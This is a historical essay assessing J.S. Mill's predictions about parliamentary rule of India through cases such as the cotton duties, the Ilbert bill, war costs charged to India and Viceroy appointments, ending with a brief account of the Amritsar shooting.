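Opium is the case that best supports Mill. English churches and missionaries had influence in Parliament, and under Pease's original motion Indian taxpayers would have paid for an English moral objection to opium. A member who opposed a similar motion in 1889 had complained that it would tax the people of India "to satisfy a British cry". When Fowler proposed that Britain should pay, another member called this an "unjust and intolerable burden" on English taxpayers. But Pease's supporters had nothing to gain, and he had accepted the principle that Britain should pay. The people he most wanted to help were Chinese, who had even fewer supporters in the Commons than Indians did.

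The other two votes fit Mill's prediction less well. In 1889 the majority sided with Indians who did not want liquor shops, and in 1893 with Indians whom the government had kept out of posts that were legally open to them. Officials with long Indian experience resisted both motions. Parliament took up complaints that these officials had their own reasons to play down, whereas Mill had expected it to listen to the wrong people. Votes on cotton duties and the cost of wars are a harder test of his forecast, because British voters had money at stake.

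In all three cases, though, the main obstacle was that the Commons had little power to compel ministers. A resolution only expressed an opinion. To force a minister to comply, members needed either an Act, which was hard to pass without the government's help, or control of his money, which they did not have. They could have threatened to bring down the government, but few members cared enough about Indian examinations to remove their own party from office over them.

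Even an Act of Parliament might not be enough to change how officials governed India. In 1870 Parliament allowed the government of India to appoint Indians to senior posts without the London examination, but left officials there to write the rules. Sir William Wedderburn, a retired member of the Indian service who supported Paul's motion, said they took nine years to do so and then used the posts to reward their favourites. He also pointed out that the heads of the service went on to join the Council of India in London, so the men who were supposed to control the officials in India represented them instead. Wedderburn was a committed reformer and his account may be partial, but the long delay is hard to excuse. Mill had wanted expert administrators to protect India from Parliament, but in this case they used their position to protect their own interests.

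The Commons could still embarrass a minister. Salisbury and Cranbrook both gave way to the Council of India in the 1870s, partly because they feared how members would use its objections. The opium vote of 1891 probably also helped bring about the royal commission. Parliament had most influence when a minister feared looking foolish or was already inclined to act, as Morley was in 1906.

### The verdict of 1918

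In their 1918 report on Indian reform, Montagu and the Viceroy, Lord Chelmsford, criticised Parliament's interest in India as neither well sustained nor well informed, and said the House had stopped exercising control just when it acquired that power. They regretted the loss of the charter inquiries and partly blamed it for Britain's failure to work out a steady policy towards Indian nationalism.

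The report reprinted in *Indian Constitutional Documents* shows low expectations of ordinary parliamentary scrutiny in its discussion of provincial budget disputes. Under its plan, elected Indian ministers would run some departments in each province while officials ran the rest, and the two sides might quarrel over the budget. Somebody had suggested settling such disputes by laying papers before Parliament. The report rejects this as even more "idle" than sending them to the government of India.

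Montagu proposed two changes at Westminster. The Commons should vote the Secretary of State's salary, so that a debate on India would end in a real decision. Each year a select committee from all parties should study Indian affairs and report before that debate, so that some members would learn about the country. Critics said a committee would drag India into party politics, but Montagu replied that nothing was more likely to keep it out than an all-party committee.

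Parliament accepted the first change in the Government of India Act 1919. A joint committee of both Houses examined the bill, and members had its report when they debated the details in December. The Act also revived something of the old charter system by providing for a commission to review the new arrangements after ten years. The government of India now had a date by which it would have to account for itself, for the first time since 1853.

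## Did English interests win at India's expense?

Mill's fourth prediction was that English settlers and commercial interests would get their way against Indians because ministers would find it easier to give in. Many British voters earned their living by making cloth for India, and cotton manufacturers got most of what they wanted from 1879 until the First World War, largely for the reason Mill gave. English settlers won a bitter dispute over Indian judges, though mainly through pressure in Calcutta. Successive British governments also made Indian taxpayers pay for wars abroad, and Parliament usually agreed.

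### A duty of 5 per cent

In the early 1870s the government of India taxed imported cotton cloth at 5 per cent of its value and yarn at 3½ per cent. According to Hansard, a member told the Commons in 1877 that duties on cotton goods had raised £872,146 in the year to March 1876. This was less than 2 per cent of India's revenue, but about half its income from import duties other than salt.

The Company had begun taxing imported cloth to raise money, when India had no cotton mills to protect. The first mill in Bombay opened in 1855. By 1875 the Bombay Presidency had 41 factories, up from 11 four years earlier, and they paid no tax on what they made. British manufacturers, mostly in Lancashire, the county around Manchester, sent a quarter of their cotton exports to India. They said the duty had lost them the trade in coarse cloth and would soon lose them the rest.

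They complained at a time when the governing Conservatives had many Lancashire seats to defend. After the general election of 1874 the party held 26 of the county's 33 seats, according to *The House of Commons and India 1874–1880* (1982). In March 1875 John Cross, a Liberal cotton spinner, asked in the Commons when the government would abolish the duties. According to Hansard, Lord George Hamilton, then the junior India minister, replied that he was waiting for a report from India.

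### Salisbury against Northbrook

Salisbury had already told the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, to send him every important bill before passing it, unless it was urgent. The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury's New Policy* describes how this order led to a quarrel over cotton. On 15 July 1875 Salisbury wrote that India should abolish the cotton duty as soon as it could. Three weeks later Northbrook and his officials passed a new Tariff Act that kept the duties on cloth and yarn. They did so without first sending it to London or waiting for the unofficial members of the legislative council to arrive.

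Northbrook made some concessions to Lancashire. He lowered the official values used to calculate duty on British cotton goods, and he put a 5 per cent duty on imported raw cotton, which would have made it harder for Bombay's mills to spin finer yarn. But he thought the cloth duty was a painless tax and that any replacement would be more oppressive. He defended his haste by saying that traders would speculate if they knew a change was coming, which was why British governments kept their budgets secret.

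Salisbury did not accept this. He rejected the tax on raw cotton and told Northbrook to telegraph before he called any bill urgent again. The Spectator reported that people in India were convinced the quarrel had caused Northbrook's resignation, although the two men also disagreed about Afghanistan.

Salisbury's despatch of July 1875 makes it hard to explain his policy by free-trade principle alone. Lord Lansdowne, a later Viceroy, read parts of it to the Lords in 1894. According to Hansard, Salisbury had written that the effect of the cotton duty was "probably insignificant" and that manufacturers in both England and Bombay exaggerated it. He did not think the duty was making clothes expensive for India's poor. He worried about the political trouble caused by the belief that it did harm, and he expected that Parliament would not tolerate it for long. He was giving up about £900,000 a year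 in revenue to keep the peace with Lancashire.

### The resolutions and Lytton's decision

On 10 July 1877 Hugh Birley, a Conservative member for Manchester, asked the Commons to call for repeal "without delay". Jacob Bright, a Liberal member for the city, seconded him. Fewer than forty members were present when Birley began, and the debate could continue only because others came in.

Bright said he would oppose the duty even if he represented Indians, because it taxed them twice, once for the treasury and again for the millowners, who could charge more because of it. This was a respectable argument, but Sir George Campbell, the former governor of Bengal, pointed out that salt was a necessity and was taxed far more heavily. Henry Fawcett noticed that nobody had quoted a single Indian in favour of repeal.

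Hamilton persuaded the House to add that repeal should come "so soon as the financial condition of India will permit". Fawcett thought these words made the motion harmless, and the amended motion passed without a vote.

The words about India's finances gave India very little protection. The government of India removed some of the duties in 1878, and in March 1879 Lord Lytton, who had succeeded Northbrook, exempted all the coarser grey cloth. Those words should have delayed the exemption, because Lytton's government was paying for a war in Afghanistan, India had just suffered a terrible famine, and the rupee was losing value against the pound. Most of Lytton's Executive Council opposed him. He overruled them with a power, confirmed by an Act of 1870, that let a Viceroy act alone when he judged that essential British interests in India required it.

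Lytton had expert support from his finance member, Sir John Strachey, so he was not defying everyone who knew India. But the historian Sarvepalli Gopal, quoted in *The House of Commons and India 1874–1880*, says Lytton believed that the British should rule India in their own interests and, where possible, in those of the Conservative party.

In April the Commons passed a second resolution, welcoming the cut as a step towards abolition and leaving out the condition about India's finances.

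Lytton's exemption also changed which cloth people bought, and this helped to shape every later argument. Spinners grade yarn by the number of standard lengths, or hanks, that weigh a pound, so a higher number means a finer yarn. India now admitted cloth duty-free if it contained no yarn finer than 30s. Elijah Helm, secretary of the Manchester Chamber of Commerce, writes in *The Indian Duties on Cotton Goods* (1896) that cloth made from 30s remarkably quickly replaced much of the finer cloth still subject to duty. Helm was hardly neutral, but the episode does show that buyers would change cloth to avoid a small tax.

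In 1882 the government of India, this time with a surplus, abolished the remaining cotton duties and nearly all its other import duties. The finance member, Evelyn Baring, was a committed free trader, and even Northbrook was pleased. The next twelve years tested Lancashire's claim that the duty had destroyed its trade in coarse goods. According to figures a later minister gave the Commons, recorded in Hansard, imports of coarse grey yarn into Bombay fell from 160,000 pounds in 1879 to 55,804 in 1884 and 8,500 in 1894. The trade did not recover after the duty was abolished, so cheap labour and locally grown cotton had probably mattered more than the duty.

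### Cotton alone, 1894

The rupee fell from 1s. 9d. in 1890 to little more than 1s. 2d. by early 1894. India had to make large payments in sterling, and the fall left it about 35 million rupees short. The Viceroy's government asked to bring back a general import duty of 5 per cent, and the cabinet agreed but exempted cotton.

The new duties would raise 11.4 million rupees without cotton, compared with between 22.5 and 25 million if cotton had been included. To make up part of the difference, the government of India took money from the provinces and stopped nearly every new public building it had not yet committed itself to. It had already suspended most of its famine fund. Sir Griffith Evans, a Calcutta barrister on the Viceroy's legislative council, warned that delaying better water supplies for the army meant preventable deaths among soldiers.

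Lord Lansdowne, who had just come home from India, told the Lords in July, as Hansard records, that the government there had needed the consent of a minister who "had to reckon with Manchester". Lord Kimberley, the minister who had made the decision, did not really deny it. He said that India's finances were too uncertain for a hasty change and that Parliament had condemned the duties in 1879. But he admitted that he had overruled all eleven members of the Council of India who were present, and that fear of opposition in England had weighed heavily with him. The Lancashire manufacturers had told him that, whatever their party, they would use every means they had to destroy such a duty.

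Kimberley had made his decision before he met those manufacturers, so their threat cannot have caused it. He gave way to trouble he expected, as Mill thought ministers would. He also argued that India would be worse off if he allowed the duty and an agitation then forced him to withdraw it. He may have been sincere, but the same reasoning would have let any group with enough votes stop any Indian tax.

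Northbrook complained that Kimberley had explained himself to a deputation with an interest in the outcome before giving Parliament or India any published reasons. Lansdowne thought opinion in India had never been so united. Officials and merchants objected, and the English in India, unusually, sided with the Indians.

### What the excise did to prices

Kimberley had promised to reconsider if India's finances did not improve, and they got worse. His successor, Henry Fowler, agreed to a duty on cotton provided that it did not protect Indian mills. In December 1894 the Indian government put a duty of 5 per cent on imported cloth and yarn and, to offset it, an excise of 5 per cent on the finer yarn spun in Indian mills. Evans told the Indian Legislative Council that its almost unanimous protest had "borne fruit, though late".

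The excise applied only to yarn finer than 20s. The Indian side had asked for the limit to be 24s, and Fowler said he carried the lower limit by a single vote. About four fifths of the yarn from Indian mills was coarser than 20s and therefore exempt.

Lancashire objected again. Its spokesman in the Commons was Sir Henry James, the member for Bury and a Liberal Unionist, then in opposition. He pointed out that imported cloth paid duty on its full value, including the weaving, bleaching and dyeing, while the Indian mill paid only on the yarn. James estimated that yarn made up 60 per cent of the value of the Indian cloth. On that estimate, if an English and an Indian piece each cost 100 rupees before tax, the tax is 5 rupees on the English piece and 3 on the Indian. If sellers pass the whole tax on to the buyer, the English piece costs 105 rupees and the Indian piece 103. An Indian piece made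 of coarse yarn, which was not taxed, still costs 100.

James had a point, but he exaggerated it. In another example, he added a farthing of duty to a pound of yarn worth 3d., which would be a tax of more than 8 per cent.

In February 1896 the government of India replaced this arrangement with a 3½ per cent duty on all imported cloth and an equal excise on all cloth woven in Indian mills. Yarn and handloom cloth became free of duty. The table shows the tax on the same two pieces of cloth at these and later rates.

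| Period | Import duty on cloth | Excise in India | Imported cloth | Indian mill cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts of 1878–79 | 5% | None | 105 | 100 |
| 1882–94 | None | None | 100 | 100 |
| December 1894, fine cloth | 5% | 5% on yarn | 105 | 103 |
| December 1894, coarse cloth | 5% | None | 105 | 100 |
| From February 1896 | 3½% | 3½% on cloth | 103.5 | 103.5 |
| From 1917 | 7½% | 3½% on cloth | 107.5 | 103.5 |
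| 1922 | 11% | 3½% on cloth | 111 | 103.5 |
| 1926 | 11% | None | 111 | 100 |

The change of 1896 made fine English cloth cheaper and coarse Indian cloth more expensive. A year earlier, Fowler had refused to tax coarse cloth because the poorest Indians wore it, calling such a tax "grievous" and "oppressive". Lancashire sold hardly any coarse cloth, but Helm defended the tax by pointing to 1879 and arguing that buyers would give up fine cloth for coarse if coarse cloth was untaxed. He was probably right that some would, but this meant taxing poor people's clothes in case better-off buyers switched to them. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce accepted the new arrangement.

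### When the Commons said no

Between those two changes, the Commons rejected a motion supporting Lancashire. On 21 February 1895 James moved the adjournment of the House in protest at the new duties. He complained that Fowler had listened to officials and millowners in India and had forgotten that he was "a British Minister also". Fowler said he took being called only an Indian minister as a compliment. He added that some people in India were calling him the Secretary of State for Lancashire.

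He then answered James's remark that India had no direct representatives in the House by saying that every member, whatever his constituency, was "a Member for India". Dadabhai Naoroji begged the House not to let a telegram go to India the next morning saying that the motion had passed. The motion was defeated by 304 votes to 109.

This vote is the best evidence against Mill in the dispute. More than 60 per cent of the House took part, a far higher share than in the contested votes on India of the previous six years, and the House sided with India against one of Britain's largest industries. Party loyalty explains some of the support, since a defeat would have endangered a weak Liberal government. But Sir Frederick Milner, a Conservative who called that government "pernicious", voted with it because he thought the motion would do serious harm.

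India's victory lasted a year. After the Conservatives won the election of 1895, Hamilton, who had voted with James, became Secretary of State. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that August that the February vote could fairly count as approval of the duties, but that members had voted that way because of an undertaking from Fowler. Fowler had promised to correct any protection that Lancashire could prove, and that promise opened the way to the excise of 1896.

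The officials who spoke for India had interests of their own. James quoted Pherozeshah Mehta, an Indian member of the legislative council, who said that the deficit owed "not a little" to extra pay British officials had secured to offset the fall of the rupee. Mehta thought they had courted Indian support for the cotton duty partly for that reason. Sir George Chesney, who had sat on the Viceroy's council, replied that the allowances went to poorer European employees and that the men who decided on the duty gained nothing from them. Even if he was right, an English interest was also winning in India, and Mill's expert administrators were badly placed to resist it.

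### Votes or free trade?

Historians disagree about why ministers treated Indian cotton this way. Indian nationalist writers have blamed Lancashire's votes, while others give more weight to ministers' sincere belief in free trade. The difference matters for testing Mill's forecast, because a minister who honestly thought repeal was good for India was not giving way to pressure.

Belief in free trade explains some of the record well. Britain charged an excise on its own spirits to match the duty on foreign ones, so a countervailing excise was ordinary British practice, not invented to hold India back. In 1882 India also gave up duties unrelated to Lancashire. Sir Louis Mallet, the India Office's permanent head, had negotiated lower tariffs in Europe for years before he turned to India's.

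But a government acting on free-trade principles would have opposed duties on other goods at least as strongly as duties on cotton, and ministers did not. When jute manufacturers in Dundee complained about Indian tariffs in the 1870s, the India Office had difficulty even finding out what the duty on jute was. In 1894 ministers accepted duties on paper and woollens, both of which Indian factories made, but exempted cotton, where Indian and British mills mostly sold different goods. Baring had said years before that the free-trade case against the general duties was even stronger than the case against the cotton duties.

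Ministers believed the argument for free trade, but Lancashire's votes seem to explain why they kept applying it to cotton, even in 1879 and 1894, when India badly needed the revenue. Responsibility to Parliament caused this in the way Mill expected. The Viceroy resisted in 1875, most of his council in 1879, and the whole Council of India in 1894. Each time, the man who overrode them belonged to a party that needed votes in Lancashire.

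### How Lancashire lost

The First World War ended this arrangement. In 1917 the government of India offered Britain £100 million towards the war and raised the duty on imported cloth to 7½ per cent to help pay for it, without raising the excise. Lancashire's MPs protested, but the cabinet wanted the money and the Commons approved. Indian mills now had an open advantage over British ones for the first time since the 1890s.

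Two years later a committee of both Houses recommended that London should, as far as possible, stay out of tariff questions when the government of India and its legislature agreed. It warned that nothing was more likely to damage relations than a belief that London dictated India's tariffs "in the interests of the trade of Great Britain" (quoted in Arthi, Lampe and colleagues, *The Impact of Interwar Protection*, 2020). Ministers accepted the recommendation in 1921 as a convention, not a law. By 1922 the duty on cloth was 11 per cent.

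In December 1925 the government of India decided to end the cotton excise. Lancashire members had been able to frighten a cabinet thirty years earlier, but the Auckland Star's *Indian Cotton Duty* (1925) reported that they now expected a serious blow to their industry and thought that "no effective protest will be possible".

British manufacturers still kept some advantage in India. In the 1930s India taxed British cloth at up to 25 per cent and other foreign cloth at up to 75 per cent, a rate aimed mainly at Japan. Arthi and colleagues estimate that Indian protection reduced total imports by about 10 per cent but raised British cotton cloth exports to India roughly 50 per cent above what they would otherwise have been. Earlier research had blamed the tariff for most of Lancashire's decline in India, but it did not account for buyers switching from Japanese to British cloth. Indian historians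 have also argued that London kept considerable control despite the convention. Still, Parliament had helped India by giving up a power, which fits Mill's general argument better than his specific forecast.

### The Ilbert bill

English settlers in India were fewer than the cotton workers of Lancashire and had no votes there, but they were much closer to the Viceroy. In 1883 they fought a bill named after Sir Courtenay Ilbert, the legal member of Lord Ripon's council. Indian magistrates could already try Europeans in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, but in the country districts only a European magistrate or judge could. This had become awkward as Indians rose in the civil service. Behari Lal Gupta, who had tried Europeans as a magistrate in Calcutta, pointed out that he would lose that power if he were promoted to a district.

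Ilbert proposed to remove the distinction for senior judges and magistrates and for some others whom provincial governments might select. Very few Indians held such posts, so the bill would have changed little at first. But tea and indigo planters worked far from the cities, often had violent disputes with their labourers, and did not want Indian magistrates to hear the cases. Settlers demanded that Europeans keep what they called their right to trial by their own countrymen. Many said English women would be in danger.

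The settlers put most of their pressure directly on Ripon, the Viceroy. A large meeting at Calcutta's Town Hall in February 1883 denounced the bill, and the settlers formed a defence association and raised money. Members of the volunteer militia threatened to resign, and much of English society in Calcutta boycotted Ripon. Many British officials and judges sympathised with the settlers, including the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal.

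The settlers also turned to the friends in Britain whom Mill had warned about. The Times supported them, and Lord Lytton attacked the bill in the Lords. Liberal ministers defended Ripon in public, though with less enthusiasm as the quarrel went on, and the Commons never voted to stop him.

Ripon first limited the bill to the most senior Indian magistrates and judges. In December he reached a compromise with the settlers' leaders, and the bill became law in January 1884. Indian district magistrates and sessions judges could now try Europeans, but any European on trial before them could demand a jury that was at least half European or American. Indians had no matching right, so a bill meant to remove a racial privilege from the courts ended up creating a new one. Most of these distinctions lasted until 1923.

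Mill was right that settlers would win and partly right about why, since Ripon would have been in a stronger position if he had been sure of London's support. But Parliament mattered less than the settlers' ability to make Calcutta very hard to govern and the backing they often had from the permanent officials whom Mill trusted to protect Indians. In 1849, the Company's government in India had drafted laws to bring Europeans in the districts under its criminal courts, but dropped them after a similar outcry. Parliament gave Ripon useful time but did nothing to save his bill.

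### Who paid for the wars?

Clause 55 of the Act of 1858 was meant to stop British governments from fighting abroad with Indian money. Ministers needed Parliament's consent before they spent Indian revenue on military operations beyond India's frontiers, except to prevent or repel an invasion or to meet some other sudden and urgent necessity. The safeguard was weak because members of Parliament were deciding whether Indians should pay a bill that would otherwise go to their own constituents.

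British governments usually split the cost of borrowed Indian troops with India. In 1867 Britain sent an army from Bombay to Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, to free a group of captives. Parliament agreed that India would keep paying its troops' ordinary wages while Britain paid the extra costs of the expedition, which came to about £9 million. Supporters said India lost nothing, because it would have paid the men anyway. Lord Cranborne, the future Lord Salisbury, answered that Britain should not treat India as "an English barrack in the Oriental Seas". He thought ministers would fight too many small wars if they could draw soldiers from India without paying for them. One could add that if India could spare these troops for months at a time, it was probably paying for too many.

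The second Afghan War, which began in 1878, was much more expensive for India. The war cost £23.5 million, and India paid all but £5 million, according to *The House of Commons and India 1874–1880*. The Commons debated the war for seven days in December 1878 and then agreed to charge it to India. India's debt from loans raised in England rose from about £41 million in 1873–74 to £69 million in 1879–80, though famine and public works account for part of the increase.

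Ministers could argue that the war in Afghanistan was India's business because it was on India's frontier. Their opponents answered that the real quarrel was with Russia and that Britain's foreign policy had caused it. After the Liberals won the 1880 election, Gladstone's government contributed £5 million to the cost of the war. In 1882 it charged India for the Indian troops it sent to Egypt, though Egypt concerned Indian taxpayers even less than Afghanistan did. It paid back £500,000 after Ripon's government protested.

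Mill's explanation fits these charges well. No lobby had to ask for them, because every British taxpayer gained a little when India paid, and a minister who charged Indians avoided a quarrel over income tax. The cabinet initiated the charges in every case, but Parliament could refuse its consent and seldom wanted to. Such charges also arose under the double government, when the Board of Control made Indian revenue pay for an earlier Afghan war.

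Lancashire had a reason to take India's side on military costs, because India would have less need to tax cloth if Britain paid more of them. Hansard records that in the 1895 cotton debate Robert Hanbury, the member for Preston, called it "monstrous" that India had to pay £600,000 a year for training British troops in England, on top of their pay and passage. He said Britain would not dare to send such a bill to a self-governing colony. Hanbury was looking for a way to lower the cotton duty, but Indian reformers had made the same complaint for years.

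That May the government appointed a royal commission on Indian expenditure under Lord Welby, a former head of the Treasury. In its 1900 report, the majority said India should help pay for operations in which it had a direct and substantial interest, such as keeping the Suez Canal open, but not for distant wars that did not concern it. They kept most of the existing division of costs but proposed that Britain take over about £250,000 a year, mainly for moving troops, the garrison at Aden and the India Office. Three other members, Naoroji, William Wedderburn and William Caine, signed a separate report asking for much more. Britain accepted the smaller figure. At that rate, Britain would have taken more than seventy years to repay what India had spent on the second Afghan War.

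## Did India become a matter of British party politics?

Mill's fifth prediction was that party advantage would decide Indian questions and Indian appointments. India was a leading issue in only one British general election, in 1880, and the winners replaced both the Viceroy and much of his frontier policy, which no other incoming government did. Party leaders usually agreed to keep India out of party contests, and the worst quarrels, in 1920 and the early 1930s, were more among Conservatives than between parties.

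### Above party

In March 1876 Lord Halifax, the former Sir Charles Wood, told the Lords that he had always thought Indian questions "far above all Party views". According to Hansard, he reminded Lord Derby, who as Lord Stanley had been the first Secretary of State for India, that they had debated India for years in the Commons without making party points, and Derby called out "Hear, hear".

Halifax had a reason for this besides courtesy. India, unlike the colonies, had no legislature to protect it, so he thought the minister had a duty to protect Indians from "any pressure in this country for English interests". That would be much harder if the Opposition was always ready to join in.

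But he said this while attacking Salisbury's orders on the cotton duties, and he was uneasy about how it looked. The peers who had recently served at the India Office under the Liberals sat on his side of the House, as did those who had held high office in India and agreed with him. Less than three years later he led the opposition to the Afghan War in the Lords.

### The Afghan War

Afghanistan lay between British India and the territory Russia was conquering in Central Asia. Lord Northbrook, the Viceroy, and his predecessors had tried to stay on good terms with its ruler, the Amir, without forcing British agents on him. Disraeli's Conservative government wanted agents there to watch the Russians. Northbrook objected, and he resigned after this and other disputes with London. The Spectator, a Liberal paper, thought he was tired of an office that had kept "its old dignity but not its old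 independence". Disraeli replaced him with Lord Lytton, a diplomat whom the same article described as known mainly for "rather fanciful poetry".

Lytton pressed the Amir, Sher Ali, to admit British agents. According to Wolf's *Life of the First Marquess of Ripon* (1921), when talks failed in 1877, Lytton began aiming to weaken Afghanistan and break it up. In 1878 Sher Ali received a Russian mission and turned back a British one, and Lytton's army invaded.

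In the Commons that December, Samuel Whitbread, a Liberal, moved to condemn the conduct that had led to the war. Hansard records a Conservative complaining that the Opposition was showing "a degree of acrimony very unusual". The government won there and in the Lords, where Halifax's amendment lost by 201 votes to 65, according to The Spectator. Sher Ali's son signed a treaty the next May, but in September Afghan soldiers killed the British envoy at Kabul, and the army had to occupy the city.

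The Afghan war was still going on when Britain voted in spring 1880. Gladstone had been telling Scottish audiences that life in the hill villages of Afghanistan was as sacred as their own. Lord Hartington, the Liberal leader in the Commons, wrote in his election address that the government had "created a war which has destroyed a nation", and that India was cutting useful public works to balance its budget. Gladstone became Prime Minister and made Hartington Secretary of State for India, and The Spectator's *The Indian Appointments* quoted the address with approval. Many readers had expected the post to go to Northbrook, who knew the work. The article argued that India needed a minister whom the cabinet would have to listen to, and that there were "schools" of opinion among Indian officials that somebody needed to keep down. Trade was also bad in 1880, so it is hard to say how many votes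 Afghanistan changed.

### Lytton leaves with his party

Lytton resigned before the election was over. In a letter of 7 April that Wolf quotes, he argued that the talks in Afghanistan could not wait and that a Viceroy "notoriously destitute" of ministers' confidence could not conduct them. Two weeks later he offered to stay until the autumn if he did not have to carry out measures he could not accept. When he heard that his successor was coming at once, he telegraphed a protest against the government's "indecent haste". The cabinet decided to leave him "to do mischief for as short a time as possible".

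The successor was Lord Ripon, the former Lord de Grey, who had spent four months at the India Office in 1866. By Wolf's account, the government sent him out quickly partly because of the Afghan crisis and partly because recalling his predecessor quickly would please angry Radicals. On 9 May, before he left London, Ripon gave Hartington a memorandum outlining his Afghan policy. According to Hansard, the Conservative Edward Stanhope later complained to the Commons that the new ministers had chosen withdrawal after "about three weeks" in power.

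This looks like what Mill feared, but the new policy was informed. Northbrook was in the cabinet, and those members of the Council of India who followed the former Viceroy John Lawrence had strongly opposed the Conservatives' Afghan policy but had been unable to stop it. Their view became policy only after a party with a reason to attack the war won an election.

Ripon also reversed less than the speeches of 1880 suggested. Lytton had already decided to leave Kabul and had opened talks with Abdur Rahman, a nephew of Sher Ali. Ripon continued the talks, twice rejecting advice from Kabul to break them off, and recognised Abdur Rahman as Amir in July. Two leading generals, Frederick Roberts and Donald Stewart, had recommended leaving the Khyber and Kurram passes.

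The parties' real disagreement was over Kandahar, the main city of southern Afghanistan. Lytton had set up a separate ruler there and promised him British support. Ripon wanted to leave Kandahar but keep Pishin and Sibi, two districts nearer India, where a small force could protect a new railway. The Commander-in-Chief in India wanted to hold Kandahar, while Sir Garnet Wolseley, one of Britain's best-known generals, favoured keeping only the two districts. The election decided whose advice the government followed.

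Lytton had warned that there could scarcely be "a worse or more dangerous moment" to change the government of India. Seven weeks after Ripon replaced him as Viceroy, an Afghan army routed a British brigade at Maiwand, near Kandahar. Wolf, Ripon's admiring biographer, blames weak troops and poor generalship rather than Ripon. The handover probably did not cause the defeat, since the Commander-in-Chief had long thought the garrison too small. But an experienced Viceroy might have questioned the generals harder.

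In March 1881 Lytton moved a motion in the Lords, where the Conservatives had a large majority, against leaving Kandahar. The Spectator pointed out that he had earlier dismissed the city's importance in a confidential minute. His motion passed by 165 votes to 76 in what The Spectator called "an almost strictly party vote". In a similar Commons motion, as Hansard gives it, Stanhope appealed to "the true and permanent interests of India". The motion failed, and the army left Kandahar that spring.

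Mill would have expected the Conservatives to undo all this when they returned to power. They governed for most of the next 25 years, but Wolf writes that Ripon's successors kept the substance of his arrangements until the Afghan war of 1919.

Within India, Ripon's government in 1882 repealed Lytton's law on Indian-language newspapers, which Gladstone had attacked in opposition. It also finished abolishing the cotton duties that Lytton had begun to cut. Party feeling was stronger in private. Ripon wrote that he would not be surprised to find the last government had been preparing "the annexation of the moon", and Wolf regrets that Ripon never judged Lytton fairly.

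### Viceroys and changes of government

Between 1859 and 1945, a government of one party gave way to a rival party fifteen times, not counting changes that formed or ended coalitions. The new government installed a Viceroy of its own choice within a year only once, in 1880.

| Change of government | Viceroy at the time | Who had chosen him | When he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1859 | Canning | Liberals (Whigs) | March 1862 |
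| July 1866 | Lawrence | Liberals | January 1869 |
| December 1868 | Lawrence | Liberals | January 1869; the Conservatives had already chosen Mayo |
| February 1874 | Northbrook | Liberals | April 1876 |
| April 1880 | Lytton | Conservatives | June 1880 |
| June 1885, February and August 1886 | Dufferin | Liberals | December 1888 |
| August 1892 | Lansdowne | Conservatives | January 1894 |
| June 1895 | Elgin | Liberals | January 1899 |
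| December 1905 | Minto | Conservatives | November 1910 |
| January and November 1924 | Reading | Coalition | April 1926 |
| June 1929 | Irwin | Conservatives | April 1931 |
| July 1945 | Wavell | Wartime coalition | February 1947 |

*British Policy under the Raj* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2016) lists Viceroys beside prime ministers, and Sir John Lawrence's five years as Viceroy overlap with five prime ministers from both parties. Prime ministers often gave the post to a political ally, which Mill had accepted, but opponents who later took office usually let the Viceroy finish his term.

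The clearest case is Lord Mayo, whom Disraeli chose as viceroy in 1868, shortly before losing an election. Some Liberals wanted Gladstone to cancel the appointment, but he let it stand. In 1835, under the double government, the Whigs had cancelled a Conservative appointment in the same position and sent out Lord Auckland, who started the first Afghan war. On this point the parties behaved better after 1858 than before.

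The table does not show how well a Viceroy and a minister from different parties worked together. Northbrook resigned after two years under Salisbury. Lord Minto and John Morley worked together for five years, with a good deal of friction, and produced the reform of 1909, which brought more elected Indians into the legislative councils.

### Curzon's fall

Lord Curzon's resignation, the most dramatic by a Viceroy, took place under a government of his own party. Curzon, the Prime Minister Arthur Balfour and the Secretary of State St John Brodrick were all Conservatives, and Brodrick had been Curzon's friend since they were young.

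Lord Kitchener, the Commander-in-Chief in India, wanted sole charge of the army. A second soldier, the Military Member of the Viceroy's Executive Council, ran the army's administration and could criticise Kitchener's proposals in council. Curzon and his other councillors thought the government needed this second opinion. In 1905 the cabinet imposed a compromise that left the second soldier in charge of little more than supplies. Curzon tried to make the new post as strong as he could, but Brodrick refused to appoint Curzon's candidate, and Curzon resigned in August.

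Party loyalty gave Curzon little protection. Balfour's government was weak and divided over tariffs, and Kitchener, a national hero, had been threatening to resign and privately sending his side of the case to friends in London. Ministers seem to have thought they could survive losing Curzon more easily than Kitchener. This is close to what Mill meant by British politics deciding an Indian question, though no Opposition was involved. It may also have been the wrong decision for India. In 1917 the Mesopotamia Commission found that one man could not do both jobs Kitchener had wanted to combine.

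### Posts below the Viceroy

Mill also feared that ministers would use Indian posts to reward supporters. They had little chance to do so in the Indian Civil Service, which ran the districts and most of the provinces. Candidates had entered by open examination since 1855, and an Act of 1861 reserved most of the senior civil posts for members of the service.

Mill thought favouritism would return in later promotions. Some favouritism did return, as William Wedderburn complained, but the Viceroy and the provincial governments decided most promotions and had little to gain from pleasing a British party, so an official with a powerful patron in Calcutta might do well whoever was in office in London.

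Ministers still had some posts to give. The governors of Madras and Bombay usually came from British public life, and after 1869 the government chose every new member of the Council of India. The government also filled places on the Viceroy's Executive Council, especially the finance and law posts. Recruits to the Indian police did not face an open examination in London until 1893. These posts offered some room for political favours, but far less than the thousands of appointments Mill's generation remembered.

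Ripon's staff appointments show how personal the remaining choices could be. He took Colonel Charles Gordon, later famous for his death at Khartoum, to India as his private secretary, apparently because he admired Gordon's piety. Gordon resigned within days of landing, and Lady Ripon picked one of Gladstone's assistant private secretaries to replace him, who turned out to be excellent. Before leaving, Gordon urged Ripon to ask for Evelyn Baring as finance member, although he and Baring had never got on. Baring's party connections and his being Northbrook's cousin did him no harm, but he was plainly qualified.

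The examination was more effective at keeping British party patronage out of the service than at admitting Indians. In 1936 the government went back to choosing some recruits without an examination to keep up the number of British officers, because too few were getting in by competition. This was racial preference, a danger that Mill's forecast about party patronage did not cover.

### General Dyer

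On 13 April 1919 Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer marched troops into the Jallianwala Bagh, a walled open space in Amritsar, in the Punjab, where a large crowd had gathered despite his ban on meetings. There had been riots and murders in the city three days before. Without warning the crowd, he ordered his men to fire, and they fired for about ten minutes. The official count was 379 dead, and Indian estimates were much higher. An official inquiry condemned Dyer, who had said he wanted to produce a moral effect throughout the Punjab. The army removed him from his command and refused him further employment.

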